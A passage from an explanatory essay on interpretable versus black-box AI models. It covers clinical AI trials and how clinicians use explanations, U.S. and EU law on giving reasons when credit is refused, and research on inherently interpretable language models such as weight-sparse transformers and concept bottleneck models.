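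Durán and Jongsma would blame the lack of options rather than the opacity. They want such a system to rank several treatments and list their risks and side effects, so that doctor and patient can choose. That would protect her right to choose, but it would not answer her question about why the double operation came first. The doctor might answer part of it from published trials of the two operations, but if the model's ranking depends on something particular to her, those trials will not show it.

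### A trial that favours an opaque system

The best evidence for the Validation View comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* the full results of a randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Half the women had the usual double reading. For the others, a neural network scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones, and the software marked suspicious areas for them.

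In a trial, screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the usual method, and raised no more false alarms. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. Measuring these results did not require anyone to understand the network's score.

Finding harmless cancers, though, raises a screening method's sensitivity without helping anyone. A better measure is the number of *interval cancers*, which are found between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a 12% reduction that could be due to chance. Screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Since interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, most of the 1.4 extra cancers probably would not have surfaced before the next screening. Some may have become dangerous later, and some may never have mattered. The trial shows that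 AI can save hospitals a great deal of work with no sign of harm, which is valuable where radiologists are scarce, but it has not yet shown that AI reduces deaths.

It also tested one AI product in one country, as part of an arrangement in which a radiologist still read every image, so it supports London's fourth step for that arrangement. It provides no evidence on the fifth step, because no group of women had their mammograms scored by a readable model.

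### A sepsis model that outsiders tested

Hundreds of hospitals used a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was supplied by Epic, the American company whose software holds many hospitals' patient records. The model was a form of logistic regression, a relatively simple method, so it was a black box chiefly because Epic kept it secret.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them (67%). It raised alarms in 6,971 stays, of which 843 (12%) involved sepsis. The alarms were useful in only 183 stays, about one in 38 of those flagged, where the patient had sepsis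 and had not received antibiotics in good time.

This case supports both sides. The Michigan team exposed the failure by comparing predictions with outcomes, without reading the formula, and hospitals that had done the same before switching the model on would have avoided the alarms. But the news site STAT reported that the model used doctors' orders for antibiotics as an input, and a doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects infection already. When Kamran and colleagues (2024) counted only the scores from before doctors had begun to act on a suspicion of sepsis, the model ranked patients little better than chance. Anyone with medical training who read the list of inputs could have warned from the start that the model might be relying on doctors' own suspicions, and publishing even a partial list would have made the test easier to design.

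Epic revised the model in 2022. According to STAT, the new version relied less on antibiotic orders, and Epic advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. Local training addresses the objection that a model developed at some hospitals does not work well at others. But it also gives each hospital a slightly different model, so a good result at one hospital is weaker evidence that the model will work at another.

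### What doctors do with an explanation

The Explanation View depends on the factual claim that explanations help doctors tell good outputs from bad ones. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (*JAMA*). They gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure, including chest X-rays, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. Some cases came with predictions from an ordinary model and others from a deliberately biased one, which might, for example, diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps, which for the biased model highlighted areas unrelated to the diagnosis.

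| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model, prediction only | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 points |

The harm from a biased model was much larger than the benefit from an ordinary one, and the heat maps barely helped. With the biased model, they provided a benefit of 2.3 points, which could easily be chance, although the uncertainty range includes a benefit of seven points. Two thirds of the clinicians had not known that AI could be biased in this way. The experiment tested only heat maps, so we don't know whether a plain statement such as "this prediction is based on age" would have helped more.

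A readable model does not guarantee better results. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) ran experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear formula that had two or eight inputs. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only its output. Those who saw the two-input formula were better at predicting its output, but no better at following it when it was right. People who saw either formula were worse at correcting large errors, such as the estimate for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra information distracted them from the apartment's odd layout.

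The participants were laypeople pricing flats, so the result may not apply to specialists. It also doesn't necessarily contradict the pneumonia case, where experts found a dangerous error by reading the model. Those experts studied the whole model before anyone used it and had time to ask whether each part made medical sense, whereas the participants saw the formula repeatedly while estimating prices. Readability may help most when people are inspecting a model, and much less when a busy user is deciding a single case.

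More recent experiments with clinicians have had mixed results. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2026) describes an experiment in which 50 radiologists and 75 less specialised readers looked for bleeding on 50 head CT scans, with no AI, with a prediction alone, or with a prediction and marks on the scan. Correct advice with marks multiplied the odds of a right diagnosis by 1.84 compared with no AI. A reader who is right 80% of the time unaided would then be right about 88% of the time. Reading was not significantly faster.

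As the title says, readers lost more accuracy by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice. This is partly because the AI was right in 80% of cases, which gave readers four times as many chances to reject correct advice as to accept wrong advice. With a worse model, the balance could reverse. The figure of 1.84 combines the effects of the advice and the marks, so it doesn't show that explaining the advice helped.

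A study in *Nature Medicine* found nearly the opposite. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), clinicians did best when they saw the AI's prediction without an explanation. People also relied on the AI more when they saw an explanation before forming their own view, which suggests that software should ask for the doctor's opinion first.

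The form of an explanation also matters. In *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave radiologists advice from a language model. The radiologists did best when the model set out its reasoning step by step. When it gave a list of possible diagnoses, a format doctors know well, they were more likely to follow wrong suggestions. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues tested a prototype network that estimates the age of a pregnancy from images. They found that clinicians varied in how much they trusted and relied on it, and in how well they performed.

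Accurate AI can reduce one kind of error while increasing another. In *Artificial intelligence assisted reader evaluation in acute CT head interpretation* (2026), AI helped readers catch more critical abnormalities but also led them to report more that were not there. Emergency clinicians using AI had about the same sensitivity as radiologists working without it.

On this evidence, explanations are a weak safeguard against a bad model, and nobody can predict from first principles whether a given explanation will help. That favours testing, but the test should cover the doctor and the model together, with whatever explanation the product displays. If the vendor changes the display, doctors are no longer using what was tested.

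### When there are too many tasks to test

London's rule limits each model to the specific tasks it has passed a test for. This is hard to apply to language models, because one model may summarise notes, translate instructions, answer clinical questions and sort messages from patients. Staff can also create a new use by writing a prompt, and they may not tell anyone they have done so.

*Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual approach to monitoring does not suit these models. A model trained to predict sepsis at certain hospitals will get worse as patients change, so a hospital knows what to watch for. A general language model, however, was not trained on a defined group of patients, and it may behave differently from one group to another in ways that are hard to foresee.

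One proposal is *capability-based monitoring*, in which a hospital groups tasks that draw on the same ability of the same model and monitors them together. For example, a hospital might use a model to summarise hospital stays, draft notes from consultations and write discharge instructions. In each task, the model occasionally leaves out important information, but too rarely for anyone to see a pattern. When the hospital looks at the three tasks together, it finds that the omissions happen when the input is too long, and shortening the input fixes all three.

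A hypothetical example shows why pooling helps. Suppose omissions normally occur in 1% of documents for each of three tasks, the rate has doubled to 2%, and the hospital checks 300 documents per task. At the normal rate it would expect three omissions per task, but it finds six. Chance alone would produce six or more about 8% of the time, so no single task looks alarming. Across all three tasks, it would expect nine omissions but finds 18. Chance alone would produce 18 or more only about 0.5% of the time.

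Pooling can also hide a fault. If the rate had doubled in the discharge instructions alone, the hospital would find 12 omissions instead of nine, and a count at least that high occurs by chance about 20% of the time. Checking the discharge instructions separately would then be more informative. Pooling therefore works for weaknesses that tasks share, but a hospital cannot know in advance which those are. Kellogg and colleagues accept that very high-risk uses will probably still need their own monitoring and human oversight.

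Nobody could check so many outputs by hand, so Kellogg and colleagues suggest that a second language model screen them and refer doubtful ones to people. But the second model may share the first one's mistakes and fail to catch them. Kellogg and colleagues say that the screening model needs validation too, which random audits of the outputs it approves could provide.

They would also require professionals to practise high-impact tasks regularly without AI. A hospital that detects a failing model can switch it off only if its staff can still do the work.

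## Credit scoring and the duty to give reasons

American law requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit, however accurate their model is, so they have less room than doctors to argue about whether a well-tested model also needs to be explained. The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which bans discrimination in lending. The details are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes and interprets.

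### What a lender owes a refused applicant

A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, the regulation published by the CFPB lets it either state its specific reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them within 60 days. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of this duty, sets several conditions:

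- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even one whose connection with repayment would puzzle the applicant, such as the age of a car.
- No fixed number of reasons applies, but more than four are unlikely to help.
- The lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough.

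Telling an applicant that their score was too low does not satisfy the duty to give reasons. A separate law requires lenders to list the key factors behind a credit bureau's score, but that list does not satisfy the duty either.

The interpretation also covers lenders that combine a model with human judgement. If a score is borderline and a loan officer then refuses the application, the lender must give reasons from both the model and the officer. A lender that uses a monitor to send uncertain cases to staff would probably also have to explain both stages.

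CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) lists the purposes that courts and Congress have given for the duty. Lenders who must explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate, and applicants who know the reasons can improve their credit or correct a mistake. If the homeowner's file includes a stranger's debt, a notice that mentions delinquent debts would alert the homeowner to the error.

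### Points lost on a scorecard

Regulation B does not prescribe one way to choose the principal reasons, but the CFPB describes two acceptable methods. Both suit a scorecard that gives points for each factor, with a higher total meaning lower risk. For each factor *j*, the lender calculates

points lost = (average points of a reference group on *j*) − (applicant's points on *j*).

The factors with the largest losses become the reasons. The reference group can be applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results to using either group.

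Here is an invented applicant who scores 170 when the pass mark is 200.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, barely passed | Points lost | Average, all applicants | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 55 | 60 | 5 | 85 | **30** |
| Card balances | 30 | 55 | **25** | 58 | 28 |
| Length of credit history | 40 | 47 | 7 | 52 | 12 |
| Recent credit applications | 45 | 42 | −3 | 45 | 0 |
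| Total | 170 | 204 | 34 | 240 | 70 |

The applicant's main problem is her payment history relative to all applicants, but her card balances relative to people who barely passed. Those people tend to have missed payments too, so her own missed payments do little to set her apart.

Both answers are correct, and the lender may use either method. If the lender lists only two reasons, the first method omits payment history, although that is where she loses the most compared with the average applicant. This is hard to reconcile with the ban on omitting a principal reason. In practice, whether a factor counts as a principal reason depends partly on which reference group the lender picks.

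She cannot learn from either list what would get her the loan. If she brought her card balances to the level of people who barely passed, she would gain 25 points and reach 195, so the lender would refuse her again.

### The same applicant and a black box

For a scorecard that simply adds up points, SHAP gives exactly the losses in the table if it uses the same reference group. The two calculations differ only when factors interact.

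Suppose a black box behaves like this scorecard but deducts another 20 points from anyone with both missed payments and high card balances. The applicant has both, so her score falls to 150. Assume that everyone who barely passed has missed payments but not high balances. Compared with that group, she incurs the penalty because of her high balances, so SHAP assigns all 20 points to them. Card balances now account for 45 lost points and payment history for 5.

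If the two problems are equally common among all applicants and almost nobody has both, SHAP splits the penalty evenly. Payment history is then the leading reason with 40 points, just ahead of card balances with 38.

So the choice of reference matters for the black box as well, and the lender may not have made it deliberately. If SHAP's background records resemble neither of the CFPB's reference groups, the lender has to show that the results are still substantially similar.

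The notice also doesn't show how missed payments and card balances interact. It lists them separately, but the 20-point penalty would disappear if she fixed either one. An additive model with a term for that pair would at least allow the notice to list the combination as a reason.

FinRegLab, an American research organisation, and Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford University tested how well explanation tools do this. In their study, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022), they applied tools from seven companies and open-source methods to underwriting models ranging from simple to complex. Some tools reliably found factors that drove the models' decisions, even in complex models. Others did worse, and no tool was best on every test. The results are more encouraging for black-box models than the disagreements between methods described earlier might suggest, but a lender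 still has to test its chosen tool on its own model.

### What monotonic constraints add

A lender can make either kind of model easier to explain by adding a monotonic constraint, which forces predicted risk to move in only one direction as an input increases. Without one, a model might rate people with five missed payments as safer than people with four, because the few people with five in its data happened to repay. An accurate explanation would then show the fifth missed payment as a point in the applicant's favour.

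If predicted risk can never fall as missed payments rise, SHAP cannot show an applicant's missed payments as lowering the risk relative to a single reference borrower with fewer of them. SHAP averages the results of comparisons between pairs of records that differ only in the number of missed payments. The applicant's higher number doesn't lower the risk in any of these comparisons, so it can't lower the risk on average.

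The constraint also makes advice safer to follow. A lender advised the 32-year-old to raise her bank balance to $14,000. If the model is monotonic in savings and income, a balance of $15,000 and a higher salary cannot lower her score. Being two years older still could, unless the lender constrains age as well. The guarantee also assumes that nothing else changes, so it would not protect someone who closed a credit card and so used a larger share of their remaining credit limit.

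A monotonicity constraint fixes the direction of an effect but not its size, so a larger balance might make no difference. It can also reduce accuracy if the real relationship changes direction. For example, people who never use their credit cards could be riskier than people who use them a little, and a model constrained to treat lower card use as safer would miss this. The constraint also doesn't determine which reference group to use. Even if the invented scorecard were monotonic in every factor, the applicant's leading reason would still change with the reference group.

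### The FICO challenge

In 2018, FICO published its home-equity data and challenged researchers to produce an explainable model of credit risk. Chen and colleagues believe this was the first public challenge on explainable AI. Much of the field works on explaining black boxes, but a team led by Rudin at Duke University entered a model that needed no separate explanation method.

*An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, by Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018), describes the team's entry, an early version of the model in the opening loan example. They report that it was as accurate as neural networks. A lender would therefore have given up little or no accuracy on these data by using a model whose reasons came directly from its own calculation.

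The full model is still too long for a letter to an applicant, so the team added shorter explanations that remain consistent with it. One kind is a rule with no exceptions in the data. An invented example is "everyone whose accounts average under 48 months and who missed a payment this year is predicted to be high risk". The method finds such a rule for a high-risk applicant in three steps:

1. It lists simple conditions that are true of the applicant.
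2. For each condition, it notes which of the people predicted to be low risk fail to meet it.
3. It looks for the smallest set of conditions such that every low-risk person fails at least one.

No low-risk person can then meet all the conditions, so the rule holds for everyone in the dataset. The third step is a minimum set cover problem. The method also favours rules with high support, which apply to many people.

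Such a rule is simple and has no exceptions in the data. The search uses only the model's predictions, so a lender could also run it on a black box. A new applicant could still be an exception, and the reason would be harder to see with a black box.

In 2021, Chen and colleagues observed that credit-rating companies, despite legal duties to explain, had little incentive to offer more than a modest explanation of each case, even if a fully interpretable model existed. They also see a practical problem with counterfactual advice, because lenders would need to know how hard each change is for each customer. Paying off a card, for example, may be easy for one applicant and impossible for another.

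### Accuracy on other loan data

The tie on FICO's data does not hold for every lender. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) compared models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within twelve months. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.734, and a neural network had an AUC of 0.792.

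This gap of 0.058 is large enough to matter. Suppose the lender sets each model's cut-off to refuse 20% of the applicants who would repay. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier for heart attacks and breast cancer, logistic regression would catch about 52% of defaulters and the neural network about 62%. For every 1,000 applicants who would default, the lender would make roughly 100 more bad loans with logistic regression than with the neural network.

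But logistic regression was the only interpretable model in the comparison, and an EBM or the Duke team's model might have closed some of the gap.

The logistic regression's Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probability and outcome, was 0.162 (lower is better). Giving every applicant a 15.2% risk would score 0.152 × 0.848, or about 0.129. So although the model ranked applicants fairly well, its probabilities were worse than a constant guess, unless the test cases had a much higher default rate. One possible cause is that training gave extra weight to defaulters. A lender would need to correct the probabilities before using them to set interest rates.

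Alcarva also measured fairness with the *disparate-impact ratio*, the approval rate of a disadvantaged group divided by that of other applicants. The models did not use sensitive attributes such as ethnicity, but the ratio was 0.67 for logistic regression and 0.58 for the neural network. If the lender approved 60% of other applicants, it would approve about 40% of the disadvantaged group with logistic regression and 35% with the neural network.

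Better accuracy therefore came with a wider difference between groups, but two methods reduced the difference with little loss of accuracy. Reweighting the training data raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered the AUC by 0.011. Adversarial debiasing, which penalises a model when its outputs reveal group membership, reached a ratio of 0.84 with an AUC of 0.765. The readable model, a plain logistic regression, had an AUC well below that and was not the fairest option here either.

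### American rules in December 2026

The CFPB has twice explained how the duty to give reasons applies to complex models. Its 2022 circular barred lenders from using an algorithm so complex that they could not give specific and accurate reasons. A lender's failure to understand its own model was no defence. An endnote added that explanation methods only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to check the approximations, which may be impossible for less interpretable models.

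In a second circular, first released in September 2023, the CFPB (2024) warned lenders not to tick the nearest reason on its sample form. If a lender's model rejects someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be enough. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where they shop, "purchasing history" is too vague, and the lender should give details such as the type of shop.

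In *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the CFPB withdrew both circulars along with 65 other documents. It cited a policy of reducing compliance burdens and its plans for less enforcement, and did not object to what either circular said about algorithms. It also said it would not prioritise action against companies that depart from the withdrawn guidance. The CFPB's *Recent updates* listed no replacement in early December 2026, although that list may not include circulars.

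Withdrawing the circulars did not change the underlying duty. The National Consumer Law Center, which publishes legal guides for lawyers who represent consumers, points out that the statute, Regulation B and the official interpretations remain as they were, and it thinks courts may still find the circulars' reasoning persuasive (NCLC, 2025). Lenders must therefore still describe the factors they actually scored. However, they no longer have the CFPB's clearest statement of how this duty applies to a black-box model, and the bureau is less likely to enforce it.

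A rule of April 22, 2026, effective July 21, changed a different part of Regulation B. According to CFPB's *Regulations and policy*, it removed the "effects test" and stated that ECOA does not recognise liability for *disparate impact*. Under that test, a neutral practice could be illegal if it disproportionately harmed a protected group, unless it met a legitimate business need that a less harmful practice could not reasonably meet as well. The law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, notes that lenders still may not deliberately use a neutral factor as a proxy for a protected characteristic.

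The rule did not change the section on refusal notices, as NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* confirms. The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims over loans secured on a home, so the homeowner in the opening example could bring one. Someone who was refused a credit card would have to rely on state law or persuade a court that the CFPB has misread ECOA. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) challenges the rule in federal court.

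The effects test gave lenders a legal reason to search for a model that was about as accurate but did less harm to a protected group, such as Alcarva's reweighted model. Refusal notices can't replace that test, because each notice concerns only one applicant. A lender could send accurate notices to everyone it refused and still have a disparate-impact ratio of 0.58.

Banks also follow guidance on managing the risks of their models. On April 17, 2026, three federal regulators replaced the 2011 version. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announces the change and rescinds a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models. The new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize banks just for ignoring it. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

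The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the regulators consider them new and fast-changing. The regulators plan to request information on how banks use these systems. If a bank used a language model to assess loan applications, the guidance would not cover the model, but the bank would still have to give refused applicants accurate reasons, because ECOA requires them regardless of the technology used.

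For the models it covers, the guidance still includes checks on whether the design is sound, whether predictions match outcomes, and whether performance holds up over time. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), another law firm's summary, finds much less detail on each check than in the 2011 version. The new version also puts less emphasis on separating the people who check a model from those who built it. Its principles still apply to purchased models that a bank cannot fully validate, so it does not rule out black-box models whose workings are secret.

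### European rules

The main European ruling on explanations is the judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union in case C-203/22, given on February 27, 2025. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) describes the case. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract worth ten euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit as too weak.

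The Court held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles a person to an explanation of how an automated decision about them was made. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm or listing every computing step is not enough, because most people could not understand either.

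The Court suggested that a company could say how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. The invented applicant might learn that an average payment history would have raised her score by 30 points, just enough to pass. An American notice that compared her with people who barely passed would list her card balances first. The European explanation would help her more, although missed payments can take years to leave a credit file.

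A company cannot refuse to explain a credit decision simply because its model is a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person scored may see. This limits the use of models that are black boxes only because their owners keep them secret.

The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the Court held that a credit bureau makes such a decision when it produces a score, if the lender gives that score a determining role. The revised Consumer Credit Directive covers credit assessments that involve automated processing, even if they are only partly automated. Since November 20, 2026, it has entitled borrowers to a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks, and to a human review.

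The EU's AI Act classifies systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Providers of these systems will have to manage risks, check the quality of the data, keep technical documentation and logs, and design for human oversight. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment postponed these duties to December 2, 2027. The Act also gives people affected by a high-risk system a right to an explanation of its role and of the main elements of the decision. Until the postponed duties apply, refused borrowers will have to rely mostly on the GDPR and the directive.

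### An adequate explanation, not a readable model

None of these rules requires an interpretable model. The CFPB's interpretation allows lenders to choose reasons in several ways, and the Court of Justice requires an explanation that the customer can understand, which a wrapper around a black-box model could supply. The AI Act requires enough transparency for a lender's staff to interpret a system's output, and its article on human oversight mentions interpretation tools as one way to do so. Rudin's proposed ban on black boxes where an interpretable model performs equally well would go further than any of these rules.

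The 2022 circular came closest to such a requirement, but it would have barred a black box only if the lender could not give accurate reasons for its refusals. The same condition arguably follows from Regulation B itself, since a lender that cannot identify the factors its model scored cannot describe them accurately.

Under these rules, a lender using a black box has more to prove than one using an additive scorecard. A scorecard's reasons come from the same points that produced the refusal, so an examiner can check the arithmetic. With a black box, the lender needs evidence that its explanation method identifies the factors that lowered the score. It could take a random sample of refusals, replace each factor named in the notice with values from the reference group, and rerun the model. The score should rise more than when the lender does the same for factors the notice left out. If it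 often doesn't, the notices are probably naming the wrong factors.

Someone outside the lender would have trouble finding out whether its notices give the right reasons. An applicant sees only one notice and can't tell a plausible but wrong reason from a right one. A regulator could demand the test results, but the CFPB has cut back its enforcement and the new bank guidance sets no standard to enforce. State authorities and courts can still act, but they would first need grounds to suspect that the notices were wrong.

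## Language models built to be interpretable

A bank can read the reasons for a refusal off a scorecard because each column of a credit file means the same thing for every applicant. It cannot do this with a language model, because text has no such columns. The fortieth word of a letter could be anything, and its contribution depends on the words around it. An additive model with one term per word would have to give "complaints" the same contribution in every review, including one that says "zero complaints".

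Pair terms could handle that phrase, but a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments has about 1.25 billion possible pairs, compared with 1,035 in the pneumonia model, and many phrases depend on more than two words. Turning the text into a table of meaningful concepts first would help, but nobody knows which concepts to use. Researchers could list 46 relevant facts about a pneumonia patient before training, but they can't list everything a model needs to know to continue any contract or computer program it might receive.

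Researchers have therefore restricted language models in other ways. Some cut most of the connections inside the model, let it learn its own concepts during training, and trace the connections that remain. Others give the model a long list of named concepts and make its output depend on them.

### Cutting the connections

Almost all language models are *transformers*. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token. Each layer in turn reads these numbers and adds to them. Attention layers move information from earlier tokens to later ones. The other layers contain thousands of small units called neurons, each of which combines numbers from a single token's list. In an ordinary, *dense* transformer, nearly every neuron connects to every number on the list, so there are too many connections to trace a calculation by hand.

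In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers at OpenAI on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights kept, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can read or change only a few numbers, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept across many places.

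The next job is to find the part of the model that performs a particular task, called a circuit. Gao and colleagues did this for 20 simple tasks:

1. They chose a task with two possible answers, such as whether to close a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark.
2. They gave every neuron, and every channel that a layer reads from or writes to, an on-off switch. Switching a unit off fixes it at its average value.
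3. They trained the switches to leave as few units on as possible while keeping the error on the task below a target.
4. The units still on, together with the nonzero weights between them, form the circuit.

These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicts code equally well. A circuit still did its task with the rest of the model switched off, and the model did the task badly without that circuit.

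The quotation-mark circuit has 12 units and 9 connections. Two neurons in the first layer respond to an opening quotation mark. One is positive for both single and double marks, so it records where the quotation began. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records which kind it was. In a later layer, an attention unit uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where it makes the matching closing mark more likely.

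A second circuit, which determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, shows how reading a circuit can help predict a model's errors. The model detects opening brackets, averages these detections over all the text so far, and produces two closing brackets if the average is high enough. In an example with invented numbers, the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in ten tokens averages 0.2, and the model correctly closes it with two. If the same list runs to 20 tokens, the average falls to 0.1 and the model closes it with one. Gao and colleagues predicted this error from the circuit and confirmed it in the full model. They could also cause an error by putting a stray bracket in a comment. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, although nobody had read those models' circuits.

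This is the language-model equivalent of spotting the asthma term, although here the researchers had chosen the task in advance. They picked three circuits that looked simple and read them by hand, taking about a day for each. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so someone might have found it without knowing what to look for. Those of the bracket circuit have hundreds, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace it without examples of the task.

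A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability, both to train and to run. At that rate, if training the dense model cost $1 million, training the sparse one would cost $100 million to $1 billion. Better methods could reduce some of the waste, such as neurons that stop responding during training. But Gao and colleagues think that networks with scattered zero weights will probably never be as efficient as dense ones, and that building a frontier model this way is infeasible. They also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

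*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a later study of these small models, finds that a substantial fraction of their nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in a dense model.

Gao and colleagues also suggest using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained a sparse model to match a finished dense one, along with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's record of a quotation mark from double to single and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close the quotation with a single mark. A second test, on colons at the end of lines of code, had a weaker effect. If this worked at scale, the sparse model would be a wrapper around the dense one, and researchers would need to test its faithfulness to the dense model,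 as with any other explanation method.

### Routing the output through named concepts

Concept bottlenecks, which make an image classifier predict human-chosen concepts before its answer, restrict only the end of a network. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, adapted them to text. Their method for sorting reviews or news articles runs as follows:

1. ChatGPT lists concepts for each class, such as "overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews.
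2. A program that compares meanings scores every training text on every concept.
3. An ordinary language model gets an extra layer with one neuron per concept, and training pushes each neuron to match its concept's scores.
4. A final layer multiplies each neuron's value by a weight and adds up the results to score each class.

The last step is additive, so anyone can see how much the concept "overpriced" counted against a restaurant, or delete that concept. The concept scores in the second step are rough, so Sun and colleagues also tried correcting them. The table gives the share of test texts that each version classified correctly.

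| Dataset | Ordinary model | Concept model, raw scores | Concept model, corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 94.6% | 90.1% | 94.1% |
| Yelp reviews | 97.8% | 93.1% | 98.1% |
| News topics | 95.1% | 90.1% | 94.5% |
| Wikipedia topics | 99.2% | 98.3% | 99.3% |

With the correction, the concept model is as accurate as the ordinary one, a version of RoBERTa that also supplies the concept model's lower layers. But the correction sets a concept's score to zero whenever the text belongs to a different class from the concept, so a positive review that complains about high prices gets a zero for "overpriced". Training on these scores makes the "overpriced" neuron respond partly to whether the review is negative, which is the answer it is supposed to help explain. Some of the recovered accuracy may come from this.

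One of Sun and colleagues' tests fits that suspicion. When they deleted the "overpriced" neuron, the model's classification of 2,726 Yelp reviews changed from negative to positive. Another language model classified 79% of those reviews as clearly calling something overpriced. The other 564 may have changed because the neuron also carried information unrelated to overpricing, although the second model could have missed some complaints.

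Generating text is harder than classifying it, because no short list of concepts determines the next word. Sun and colleagues therefore added a second, unlabelled layer beside the concept layer in Llama 3, a model with 8 billion parameters. The model could then put everything it needs into the unlabelled layer, leaving the concept neurons with no effect on its output. To prevent this, they trained a small classifier to recover the concepts from the unlabelled layer, while training that layer so that the classifier could do no better than guess evenly among them.

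Sun and colleagues tested their model by turning one concept up, turning the others off, and checking whether it wrote about the chosen subject. With 14 Wikipedia topics, it did so 76% of the time, compared with 21% without the extra training. On Yelp reviews, though, its text had a perplexity of 13.0, compared with 6.6 for an ordinary fine-tuned Llama 3. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is according to another model, and lower is better. Sun and colleagues consider such differences too small to affect quality, since broken text can score around 500. The concepts were also few and broad, with just four for news.

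### Steerling-8B

The company Guide Labs has taken this design much further. In February 2026 it released a model with 8 billion parameters (*Steerling-8B*, 2026), and in June it published a full description, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. No suitable list of concepts existed, so the company built one. Its software extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents, merged them into about 33,000 concepts, and labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text.

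Just before Steerling picks a word, it splits its internal list of numbers *h* into three parts:

*h* = *k* + *u* + ε.

Here *k* is a weighted sum of named concepts, *u* is a weighted sum of a much larger set of unnamed concepts that the model finds during training, and ε is the remainder. The score for each possible next word is a linear function of *h*, so it splits exactly into contributions from each concept and from the remainder. In one example, a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock. The concepts that contribute most to part of the reply are "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets", followed by "Retail Speculative Trading".

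Steerling also makes the choice of baseline for integrated gradients less arbitrary. The model learns by filling in masked words, so it is trained to treat a mask as "no information here". Guide Labs uses masks as the baseline when it estimates how much each word of the prompt mattered. The limits that Bilodeau and colleagues proved for integrated gradients still apply.

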